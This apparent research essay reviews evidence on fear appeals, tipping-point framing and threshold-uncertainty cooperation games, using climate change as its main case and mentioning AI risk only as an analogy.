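Suppose the pressure on a system will reach 10 if nobody acts and 8 if people do. If the risk is gradual, each unit of pressure causes 10 units of harm. If there is a threshold, pressure below it causes no harm, and crossing it causes 100 units of harm.

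| How the risk works | Harm without action | Harm with action | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Limit at 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit at 9 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Limit at 7 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The effort that would prevent a fifth of the gradual harm prevents all of the harm if the limit is 9. It prevents none of it if the limit is 7, even if the pressure today is only 6 and the system has not tipped. A gradual message never implies either extreme, because under gradual change every reduction in pressure helps a little.

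The word "close" is therefore ambiguous. One reader may think the limit is at 9 and now is the time to act, while another may think it is at 7 and give up. A writer who wants readers to act has to tell them where the limit is and what the available action can still achieve.

"Too late" can also be true of one tipping point without being true of the whole danger. A reader who learns that an ice sheet has passed its tipping point may conclude that cutting emissions is pointless, although the cuts could still protect the Amazon. That follows only if there was a single tipping point and the harm beyond it cannot get worse.

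### Acting on the danger or on the fear

The voter in the example calmly compares two probabilities, but frightened people may behave differently. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages persuade people and others make them turn away. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied the model to warnings about environmental and technological risks.

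According to the model, a person first judges how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they give it no further thought. Witte's example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the American authorities advised about 80 million households to test for it. Although the tests were simple and cheap, few people responded, because they thought the gas was less dangerous than it is and assumed that their own homes had less of it than average.

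If the threat seems serious, people then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. When a message doesn't address efficacy, they rely on past experience and prior beliefs.

The response then depends on how the two judgements compare. If efficacy outweighs the threat, people try to control the danger by changing their attitudes, plans or behaviour. If the threat outweighs efficacy, they try to control their fear. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger, or reject the message as manipulative. Witte gives the example of a person at risk of skin cancer who thinks "it's too late for me" and resolves not to think about it. In the model, the size of the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

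Witte calls the place where threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. People who are confident in the remedy never reach it, so a more frightening message persuades them more. People with little confidence reach it at once. Those in between are persuaded more as the threat grows, until the danger suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up.

The model and the formula give different predictions for some messages. Suppose an action always halves the risk. If the chance of harm without action rises from 40% to 60%, the chance with action rises from 20% to 30%, and the benefit of acting grows from 20 units to 30. Under the formula, people then have more reason to act. Under Witte's account, the threat has grown but the remedy has not improved, so some of them may pass the critical point and stop listening.

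People who give up because they have concluded that action is useless will still rate the danger as high, while those who give up to defend themselves against fear will play it down. If a threshold message lowers both willingness to act and perceived risk, defence against fear is the more likely explanation.

Witte relates her model to the psychologist Paul Slovic's classification of hazards by how much people dread them and how poorly people feel they understand them. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste score high on both. Witte argues that people see such hazards as a grave threat they can do little about, the combination that leads to fear control. A permanent loss of control over AI would probably fall into the same group.

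She also notes that after the Chernobyl accident, European governments reassured their citizens that domestic reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. Forty percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43% asked about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity.

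One part of the model fits political risks badly. Witte counts angry protests by people who live next to a reactor as a way of controlling fear. Getting angry at a leaflet about skin cancer does nothing to prevent the disease, but a protest can close a reactor or lead to a law. For dangers that no individual can avert alone, including those from AI, behaviour that Witte classes as defensive may be the most useful thing a citizen can do.

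### What fear appeals do on average

Psychologists have tested frightening messages, or fear appeals, for decades. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. For each sample, they compared the group that received the most frightening message with a group that received a milder one, a neutral one or none. They averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

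Fear appeals moved people towards the recommended action by d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35. The results varied far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular message. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by d = 1.00. Much of the fear a message creates apparently doesn't change people's attitudes or plans.

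Tannenbaum and colleagues used these data to test two versions of the claim that a frightening message needs a statement about efficacy. In the strong version, a message without one pushes people away from the recommended action. In the weak version, it still works, but less well. The average effect was 0.43 with an efficacy statement (92 samples) and 0.21 without (154 samples). Both averages are reliably above zero, which supports the weak version and contradicts the strong one.

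No other condition they examined reliably backfired either. The lowest average effect was −0.11 (confidence interval −0.41 to 0.18), in 18 samples where the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. In 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did about as well on average as the moderate one (d = −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24), although the interval is wide enough that a small gain or loss is possible.

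The reversal Witte describes should occur only when people have little faith in the recommended action, so the averages could hide it. Several experiments in the database tested a threat separately with weak and strong assurances about that action. The table shows the effect of the more frightening message in three of them.

| Recommended action | Number of people (weak, strong) | Effect with weak assurance | Effect with strong assurance |
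|---|---|---|---|
| Seek help for bulimia | 22, 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Use condoms against HIV | 30, 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Stop smoking | 277, 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |

In all three, the threat worked much better when people also learned that the remedy was effective or feasible. The two negative figures come from very small groups, and their rough confidence intervals include zero (the first runs from about −1.5 to 0.3). The largest experiment found no effect when assurance about the remedy was weak. Frightening people without giving them confidence in the remedy may often be useless, but these results do not show that it does harm.

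One experiment on exercise, with 40 people in each comparison, does not fit the pattern. The threat had its largest effect (1.42) when the message contained no efficacy statement, and practically none (−0.11) when it included a statement that people were capable of exercising.

Fear appeals also had a larger effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than when they recommended something people must keep doing (0.21). If the same holds for politics, a frightening message will win signatures more easily than it sustains a campaign. However, the studies were not randomly assigned to a topic or a type of message, so in both this comparison and the one between messages with and without efficacy statements, the studies may differ in other ways that affect persuasion.

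### Whether the remedy works and whether people can use it

The 2015 analysis combined statements that the remedy works (response efficacy) and statements that people can carry it out (self-efficacy) into one category. It also grouped messages that left efficacy out with messages that cast doubt on it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated all of these. It analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, counting only intentions and behaviour, and found an overall effect of 0.31.

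| Content of the frightening message | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy works | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| Nothing on whether it works | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| Doubt about whether it works | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| People can carry it out | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| Nothing on whether they can | 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| It is hard to carry out | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |

Telling people that the remedy works roughly doubled the effect, but also telling them that they could carry it out did not detectably increase it. Contrary to what Bigsby and Albarracín had expected, messages that cast doubt on the remedy did no worse than messages that left open whether it works.

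This last result is only weak evidence against the idea that "too late" wording causes fatalism, because the doubtful messages were mild. One was that people can catch HIV even while using a condom, and another was that breast self-examination is less effective at detecting cancer. Those readers still had a remedy worth using. In the formula, these messages narrowed the gap between the two chances, whereas a message that the limit has already passed closes it.

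The weak result for self-efficacy may also reflect the topics, since about 80% of the messages concerned health. Most adults already know that they could buy a condom or make an appointment, so reassuring them that they can tells them little. But a citizen who reads that governments must slow down AI has no obvious way to bring that about. People's belief that they can succeed together probably matters much more in that case, and these experiments hardly examined it.

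An earlier meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, suggests the opposite about self-efficacy. Interventions that raised people's belief in both the remedy and their own ability had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for those that raised only belief in the remedy. Each figure comes from no more than eight studies. Sheeran's team sorted interventions by whether beliefs had changed, while Bigsby and Albarracín sorted messages by what they contained. A sentence of encouragement may fail to convince people that they are capable.

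The 2022 analysis does not independently confirm the 2015 one. Dolores Albarracín worked on both, the second started from the first's list of studies, and the new search added only 15 of the 158 comparisons.

Environmental messages had the smallest effect in the later analysis, at 0.06 (interval 0.02 to 0.11) across 11 comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, had found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, but their interval was wide enough (0.02 to 0.45) to be compatible with the later figure. The effect may be weak because a person who stops flying barely changes the climate, whereas one who stops smoking reduces their own risk of cancer. An individual likewise has little influence on the risk from AI. For warnings about shared dangers, the environmental figures are a safer guide than the overall average of about 0.3.

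### Why researchers still disagree about fear

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, a 2021 paper, describes a decades-old dispute. Gerjo Kok and colleagues argued in 2018 that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases, and several groups of researchers published replies. The two sides partly measure different outcomes. A 2013 meta-analysis of behaviour alone, co-written by Kok, found a small average effect that was not significant (d = 0.11, p = 0.22) across eight comparisons. The larger analyses are more precise because they include intentions, which are easier to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that fear made no difference to whether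 people had a tetanus vaccination.

There is also little evidence about fear, the emotion at the centre of Witte's model. She argued that fear itself leads people to reject a message, while their judgements of threat and efficacy can lead them to accept it. Testing this requires measuring how afraid people feel, but 71% of the samples in the 2015 analysis did not include this measure. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore describe their results as effects of frightening content, and note that the same messages may also have caused disgust or anger.

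*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (2013) raises a more basic doubt, drawing on work by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and others. On this view, fear works mainly as feedback and does little to cause behaviour directly. For example, a driver who frightens himself by overtaking on a bend remembers the feeling and resolves never to do it again. If this is right, fear is least useful for a danger with a point of no return, because the lesson would come too late to apply. People would have to learn from smaller failures or from imagining the large one.

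### Doubts about humanity's response to tipping points

Rob Bellamy's *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* is the study that comes closest to measuring fatalism about tipping points. It surveyed a representative sample of 1,773 people in Britain, who saw a map of ten tipping points with the main effects of crossing each one. They then rated how effectively humanity would respond to climate change in general, to tipping points, and to a "Hothouse Earth", in which a cascade of tipping points makes the planet hotter and less habitable.

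| Humanity's future response | Climate change in general | Tipping points | Hothouse Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly to extremely effective | 28.8% | 20.0% | 19.9% |
| Fairly to extremely ineffective | 46.1% | 49.2% | 46.6% |
| Don't know | 10.7% | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| Remainder | 14.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% |

People were significantly more doubtful about responses to tipping points than about responses to climate change in general. Bellamy considers this consistent with the idea that tipping points can instil fatalism, but the percentages suggest a milder effect. The share who expected an effective response fell by 8.8 percentage points, while the share who expected an ineffective one rose by only 3.1 and "don't know" rose by 5.0. For a Hothouse Earth, a rise in "don't know" answers accounted for almost the whole loss of confidence. Many people may have been unsure what a response to an unfamiliar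 danger would involve.

Even among people who gave a rating, only about 32% expected an effective response to climate change in general, and 24% expected one to tipping points.

The survey cannot show that threshold wording caused this doubt, because everyone received the same information and no group read about the same dangers in gradual terms. Saving the Amazon once it has begun to die back may also actually be harder than reducing emissions, so a well-informed person could rate it lower whatever words the survey used. And each person rated both, which may have led them to contrast the two.

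The question also combines what humanity could do with what it will do. A person may believe that rapid emission cuts would work but expect governments not to make them. This pessimism about politics is different from believing that nothing can help, and it may even lead the person to campaign harder.

An earlier survey by Bellamy and Mike Hulme, published in 2011, covered 287 people at the University of East Anglia. Respondents expressed strong fatalism about abrupt climate change, and spoke of helplessness and the collapse of society. This shows that some people think about tipping points fatalistically, but not whether the wording causes them to. Formanski and colleagues randomised the wording and found no loss of efficacy, although their readers learned of a limit that had not yet been passed. To test the claim about fatalism directly, an experimenter would have to tell some readers that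 the limit has been passed and others that it has not, describe the same harm to both groups, and ask them whether a specific measure would still help.

Despite doubts about humanity's response, majorities in the 2023 survey supported all six kinds of action Bellamy asked about, from 56.2% for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to 82.8% for using energy more efficiently. The survey had no comparison group, so there is no way to tell whether reading about tipping points raised or lowered that support. The sense of futility appeared mainly in objections to adapting to a changed climate. Some people with egalitarian views said that adapting felt like giving up, and that some tipping points would leave nothing to adapt to.

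## Whether alarming messages change behaviour

Frightening messages change attitudes and intentions more reliably than they change behaviour. Researchers have used megastudies, which test many messages at once, to find out whether alarm about a shared danger leads to action. Three megastudies on climate change had more than 100,000 participants in total.

Some of the messages in these three studies are alarming, but the researchers never compared a warning about a limit or a point of no return with a gradual account of the same harm. The results therefore apply to alarming messages in general, and we can't tell from them whether mentioning a tipping point has any further effect.

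### More sharing, fewer trees

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and writing exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, and said whether they would share a climate post on social media.

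The last task was optional. Participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, the researchers paid for a real tree, up to eight. The work was dull and people could stop whenever they liked, so earning each tree took some time and effort.

One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* (Doell, Todorova and colleagues, 2024) describes it as scientific facts about the impacts of climate change, written in the style of real news stories. The description doesn't mention limits, abrupt change or irreversibility. Even if some of the facts concerned permanent damage, participants read them all together, so the effect of those facts can't be separated from the effect of the rest.

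| Outcome | Most effective message | Effect of the doom message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Local disasters and impacts, +2.3 | None on average |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | Writing a letter to a child, +2.6 | None on average |
| Willingness to share a post | Doom message, +12.1% | +12.1% |
| Pages of the tree task (0–8) | None beat the control group | Fewer pages |

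The effect on sharing is large for a climate message, with a 94% probability that it lies between 9.8% and 14.6%. It extended to people who generally don't believe in climate change. However, the post itself was an unalarming tip that giving up meat and dairy for two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60%. People who had read the frightening facts said they were more willing to share this remedy.

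The doom message's effect on support for climate policy appeared to vary with people's belief in climate change, and it appeared to reduce support among those whose belief was below about 65 out of 100. Few participants were in this group (the average belief was 85.7), and participants' beliefs before reading had to be estimated. The finding still matters to anyone hoping to persuade doubters with alarming messages.

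Only 63% of the people assigned to write the letter to a child ended up in the final data, compared with 74% of the control group and 76% of the doom group. Those who finished the letter may have cared more about the climate to begin with, which could have biased that group's results.

### Why people planted fewer trees

*Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action*, a Scientific American article by members of the research team, suggests that individual acts might seem futile to someone who has just read about the enormous stakes. That would fit the worry about fatalism, since eight trees do little against a catastrophe and seem to do even less when the catastrophe sounds worse.

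But people also planted fewer trees after writing the letter to a child and after reading an invitation to join their fellow citizens in cutting emissions. Neither message contained anything frightening, so a sense of futility can't easily explain those results.

Tiredness might explain why some messages reduced planting, since those messages also took the longest. The typical participant spent 213 seconds on the doom message and 71 seconds on the Dickens passage. But when Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, some of the negative effects remained, and five other messages now appeared to increase planting.

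That adjustment is hard to interpret. The five messages that improved were the five shortest, and four of them took less time than the Dickens passage. If long messages reduce planting by using up people's time, the adjustment should have improved the results for the long ones. Perhaps it didn't because slow readers are also more conscientious and complete more pages, which would make time spent a sign of diligence as well as a cause of fatigue.

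The task also made a decrease easier to detect than an increase, because 53% of people in the control group finished all eight pages and could not have done more.

Vlasceanu and colleagues considered whether agreeing to share a post or support a policy had let people feel they had done their part. They think this is unlikely, because people who supported more policies also planted more trees, whichever message they had seen. The correlation is weak evidence, since people who care about the climate tend to do more of both, even if supporting a policy makes each of them slightly less inclined to plant trees.

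In a linked experiment, neither academics nor members of the public predicted the messages' effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as "no message will work" did.

### Donations and political action

*A registered report megastudy* tested ten messages on Americans. None increased donations to environmental causes, although six shifted attitudes slightly. In five earlier replication studies with 3,216 people, the same researchers found only limited evidence that three highly cited messages were persuasive. They conclude that it is difficult to change costly behaviour with messages alone.

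Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, had more success. They tested 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans, each lasting about five minutes, while a control group watched a video on tying knots. They combined the outcomes into separate scores:

- Public advocacy covers signing up for newsletters, sharing a video, and committing to climate conversations and marches.
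- Political advocacy covers signing a petition, writing to a representative and supporting climate-friendly politicians.
- Financial advocacy covers donating, and committing to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels.

| Outcome | Most effective message | Increase over control | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advocacy | Successful collective action and its emotional benefits | 10 points | 0.30 |
| Political advocacy | Successful collective action and its emotional benefits | 6 points | 0.16 |
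| Financial advocacy | Keeping America's nature pure | 6 points | 0.21 |
| Personal lifestyle commitments | Correcting beliefs about what climate change costs households | 6 points | 0.26 |

The message about collective action described how the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, had helped advance climate policy. It told readers that taking action would make them happier and connect them with others, and asked them to write about such experiences. It ranked first for public and political advocacy and second for the other two outcomes, where it did not differ significantly from the top-ranked message.

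Goldwert and colleagues ran follow-up studies that tested the message's evidence that campaigns succeed separately from its promise of good feelings. Neither worked as well alone as both did together. In their statistical analysis, a stronger belief that action works accounted for most of the effect. However, they asked about that belief only after people had signed, donated or declined, and someone who has just signed a petition has a reason to say that petitions matter.

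The message closest to a fear appeal described rising seas, stronger hurricanes and "incredible heat waves", the injustice of who will suffer most, and possible solutions. It was less effective than the leading messages, but it is a poor test of fear because it differed from them in much more than tone. It also described worsening harm without mentioning a limit or a point of no return.

Among the published examples, only the successful message about purity hints at a deadline, with a call for readers to fight what is tainting the land "before it is too late". The phrase implies that there is still time. It appears alongside appeals to sacred monuments and national history, so the experiment cannot show whether the phrase itself helped, did nothing or did slight harm.

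The scores mix pledges with actions, so a gain of 10 points does not mean that 10% more people acted. Goldwert and colleagues therefore analysed two real actions separately: writing to representatives and donating. The message that most increased letter-writing presented climate action as patriotic and multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27. Since 41% of the control group wrote, that implies a rise to about 47%. The purity message increased donations most, by about 70 cents out of a possible $10 (d = 0.18).

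This donation result conflicts with that of the other American megastudy, possibly because the messages and donation tasks differed. Chance may also have contributed, since the best result out of 17 tends to overstate the true effect. The other study's sample size probably doesn't explain the conflict. If its 13,544 participants were spread evenly over ten messages and a control group, each group had about 1,230 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.18 almost every time.

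### Pledges, effort and cost

In Goldwert and colleagues' study, pledges far exceeded actions in the control group, which had only watched a video about knots.

| What people did or promised | Share of control group |
|---|---|
| Committed to leaving a bank that funds fossil fuels | 73% |
| Committed to attending climate marches | 65% |
| Donated some of the bonus | 49% |
| Wrote to their representative | 41% |
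| Reported signing the petition | 19% |
| Agreed to share a video | 16% |

About two thirds of respondents committed to marching, but fewer than one in five said they had signed a petition in front of them. A message that gets more people to commit to marching may change very little outside the survey.

A simple model explains why the same message can have less effect on a more demanding act. Suppose people act when their motivation exceeds a threshold, which is higher for more demanding acts. Suppose also that motivation follows a bell curve and a message raises everyone's motivation by a tenth of a standard deviation. The message then changes the behaviour only of people who were already close to acting, and few people are that close when the threshold is far above average motivation.

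| Share who act without the message | Share who act with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 4.0 points |
| 16% | 18.6% | 2.6 points |
| 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |

When an act is so demanding that only 2% of people do it, few others are close to doing it, so even a very large experiment may fail to detect a message's effect. This is a problem for campaigns that need a few committed volunteers, but not for those that need many signatures.

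The model predicts smaller gains for rare acts, but it can't explain why tree planting fell. Planting was not rare, and a message that only added motivation would never reduce it, so some messages must also have made the task feel more tiring or less worthwhile.

Sharing differs from planting in more than effort. A shared post might persuade other people, so it can seem useful even to someone who doubts that their own behaviour matters. Vlasceanu and colleagues also point to research showing that negative content drives much online news consumption. Alarm may suit social media particularly well, in which case its effect on sharing is weak evidence of its effect on other low-effort acts.

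The real donations in these experiments also cost participants less than it might seem. Goldwert and colleagues carried out the choices of only 100 randomly selected participants, roughly one in 300, so giving away the full $10 cost about three cents on average, although participants did not know the exact odds. The voucher donations that Formanski and colleagues collected also depended on winning a lottery. The tree task is a stricter test because it took time from everyone who did it.

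### Imagining a good or a terrible future

The megastudies don't settle whether fear itself contributes to action or whether people need hope. *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared fear and hope in two experiments, with 413 and 440 Americans who accepted that humans are changing the climate. Some imagined a future in which the world had dealt with climate change, and others imagined one in which it had not. They chose three pictures that matched their vision and wrote about it for at least three minutes.

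Everyone then rated how hopeful and afraid they felt, and how strongly they intended to act, for example by protesting, signing petitions or saving energy. Both experiments included a group that did no imagining, and the second added a group that thought about the present state of the Earth. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Experiment and task | Hope | Fear | Intention to act |
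|---|---|---|---|
| 1: No task | 3.40 | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| 1: Good future | 3.62 | 3.80 | 4.01 |
| 1: Terrible future | 3.06 | 4.15 | 3.80 |
| 2: No task | 3.18 | 3.43 | 3.35 |
| 2: Present state of the Earth | 2.85 | 4.22 | 3.93 |
| 2: Good future | 3.74 | 3.39 | 3.62 |
| 2: Terrible future | 2.79 | 4.40 | 3.96 |

In the first experiment, imagining a good future raised intentions compared with no task (d of about 0.3), while imagining a terrible future made no reliable difference. In the second, imagining a terrible future raised intentions (d of about 0.45), while imagining a good one produced a smaller increase that could be due to chance.

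Daysh and colleagues attribute the mixed results to hope and fear. People who felt more of either emotion intended to do more, but a terrible future increases fear and reduces hope. In the second experiment, they estimated that the terrible future raised intentions by 0.23 through fear and lowered them by 0.09 through reduced hope, compared with no task. For the good future, the estimates were a gain of 0.11 through hope and a loss of 0.12 through reduced fear, which roughly cancelled out.

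Those estimates depend on an untested assumption, because Daysh and colleagues randomised what people imagined, not what they felt. Someone who cares deeply about the climate may be both more afraid and more willing to act without the fear causing the willingness. Still, intentions correlated more strongly with fear (0.43 and 0.48) than with hope (0.23 and 0.18), which is a reason to doubt that fear generally paralyses people.

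People who thought about the present state of the planet intended to act almost exactly as much as people who imagined a ruined world (3.93 against 3.96), which complicates the case for dramatic warnings. Thinking about the planet's actual state for a few minutes was apparently frightening enough, and imagining something worse had no detectable additional effect. The study also measured only intentions, not actions such as signing a petition or giving money.

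### How long the effects last

Most of these results describe what people said or did within minutes of reading a message. Goldwert and colleagues invited participants back after two weeks and offered them similar opportunities to act. They found no difference in advocacy between the control group and any group that had seen a message.

Only about a quarter of the participants returned, and the researchers caution that this was too few to detect lasting effects. If the 8,161 who returned were spread evenly over the 18 groups, each group had about 450 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.19. The follow-up would very probably have detected the strongest message's initial effect of 0.30 on public advocacy if it had lasted in full, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. The people who returned were also about nine years younger on average than the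 original sample, and may have differed in other ways.

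## How uncertainty about the threshold affects cooperation

Governments and companies deciding whether to hold back from something that endangers everyone have to consider what the others will do, because one can give something up while another cancels the benefit. Economists study this problem with games played for real money, in which a group loses its savings unless its members together pay enough to reach a target. They can vary what the players know about the target and see who still pays.

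### A shared target and a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which six players each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, players anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The group needed €120 by the end, an average of €20 per person. If the group reached that target, players kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

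| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Groups that reached the target | Average payout if everyone pays €20 | Average payout if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

When the chance of loss was 10%, paying to reach the target left the group worse off on average than not paying, and unsurprisingly every group failed. At 50%, the two options were equal on average. At 90%, reaching the target made everyone five times better off on average, but half the groups still failed even though they all knew exactly how much they needed.

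Those players could not talk to each other. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) describes a later version with the same target, in which players could twice suggest a total for the group to aim at. If the group fell short, players were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money, the same average loss as in the earlier version. All ten groups reached the target.

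### Why a known limit makes it worthwhile to pay

Let X be each player's loss if the group misses a known target, c the cost of one unit of contribution, and s the number of units in each player's share. If everyone else pays their share, a player who holds back a single unit brings the loss on herself and everyone else. The most she can save is the cost of her whole share, so she does best to pay it if:

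X ≥ c × s

With X = 20, c = 1 and a share of 15 units, a player who contributed less than her share could save at most 15 and would lose 20. When everyone contributes their share, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

In a second equilibrium, nobody pays, because one person can't reach the target alone. Everyone prefers the safe equilibrium, but to choose it, each player has to be confident that the others will pay. Talking can create that confidence because nobody gains by breaking a promise that everyone else keeps.

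Now suppose the target could lie anywhere between a and b with equal chance. If the group contributes a total of Q units within that range, it falls short with probability (b − Q)/(b − a). One unit less raises the risk by 1/(b − a). The player who holds it back saves c and loses X/(b − a) on average. Contributing all b units, which removes the risk completely, is therefore stable only if:

X/(b − a) ≥ c, which means b − a ≤ X/c

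As before, a whole share must also cost no more than X. With X = 20 and c = 1, the range can be at most 20 units wide. The table shows what happens in a group of ten when one player holds back one unit and saves 1.

| Width of the range | Rise in risk | Average loss to that player | Average loss to all ten | Who gains from the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 2.00 | 20 | The player and the group |
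| 20 | 5 points | 1.00 | 10 | The group; the player breaks even |
| 40 | 2.5 points | 0.50 | 5 | Only the group |
| 100 | 1 point | 0.20 | 2 | Only the group |
| 400 | 0.25 points | 0.05 | 0.5 | Neither |

When the range is 100 units wide, each player is better off holding back a unit whatever the others do. But if all ten hold one back, each saves 1 and loses 2, so the game is a prisoners' dilemma.

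When the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, someone deciding whether to contribute one more unit faces much the same choice as with a gradual risk. Each unit lowers the expected harm a little, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss should matter much less. A player who cares only about averages can replace the loss X with its average without changing the condition. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, reached both conclusions for treaties between countries. He also found that a known threshold helps countries coordinate only if avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs.

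### Hiding the limit in the laboratory

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested these predictions with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, to represent the benefit of limiting gradual climate change. If the group bought too few chips, each player also lost €15. The instructions did not mention the climate.

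Before buying, players made a nonbinding proposal for the group's total and a nonbinding pledge of their own. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others were given only a range for the limit (100 to 200 chips), for the loss (€10 to €20), or for both. A spinning wheel then determined the unknown values.

| What players did not know | Groups that removed all risk | Average chips per group | Players who kept their pledge |
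|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| Where the limit lay | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

Contributions fell by half when players did not know the limit, but not knowing the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. Sixteen of the 20 groups that faced an unknown limit contributed so few chips that catastrophe was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it.

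These players cared about the danger. On average, they proposed a total of about 166 chips, more than players who knew the limit. They pledged nearly 16 each but bought only about eight. In a questionnaire, players who faced an unknown limit said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. The gap between pledges and purchases resembles the one between pledges and actions in the advocacy megastudy.

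In a follow-up study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for how wide the range of possible thresholds can be before cooperation breaks down. A player who buys an expensive chip gets €0.05 of it back, so its net cost is €0.95. The formula divides the €15 loss by this net cost, which gives about 15.8 chips as the widest range that allows full protection.

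| Possible limits | Width | Chips needed to remove all risk | Average chips bought | Groups that removed all risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down as the range widened from 10 to 20 chips, as the formula predicts. When the range was 140 to 160, no group bought even 140 chips, so all ten groups were certain to suffer the loss. The first and last rows reuse the groups from 2012, so the evidence for the sharp break comes from 30 new groups.

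### An uncertain limit compared with no limit

Comparing an uncertain limit with no limit is more useful for anyone choosing between a threshold message and a gradual one. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, ran the same game without the €15 loss, leaving only the small benefit from each chip. Groups then bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the limit was uncertain and 151 when it was known. Purely self-interested players would be expected to buy none when there was no limit or an uncertain one.

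People who faced an uncertain threshold contributed more than people who faced no threshold, but still far too little to avoid the catastrophe. The extra contributions still have value if there is also gradual harm, because each chip contributed reduces that harm.

But players in the game with no limit also had much less to lose, so the additional 28 chips may be a response to the €15 rather than to the limit. None of these experiments included a closer equivalent of a gradual message, which would spread the same total loss evenly over the missing chips.

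### Unknown odds, repeated play and contrary results

Players in Magdeburg knew that every limit in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg and colleagues (2015) also studied ambiguity, where people don't know the odds. They sent one participant to another room to distribute 50 balls over a blank grid, without telling them why. The balls set the odds of each possible limit from €0 to €240, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew these odds during the game.

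Players generally contributed less when they did not know the threshold, and their contributions were especially low and erratic when they did not know the odds either. Groups coped better if members showed early on that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) repeated part of this study with 240 people in Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds, with a limit of either exactly $120 or anywhere from $0 to $240. On average, a group had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe when it knew the limit and a 42% chance when it did not. That 42% is far above the near-zero chance in the one-round games, even though the range was wider.

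The lower success rate in the ten-round game also makes cooperation look worse than it was. In that game, people who have paid a lot have little left to protect, so paying $240 for complete safety isn't worthwhile for a group. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, a group would do best by paying about $107 in total, while purely self-interested players would pay about $11. Groups actually paid $101, close to the best total, perhaps because players could see and respond to each other's payments from round to round.

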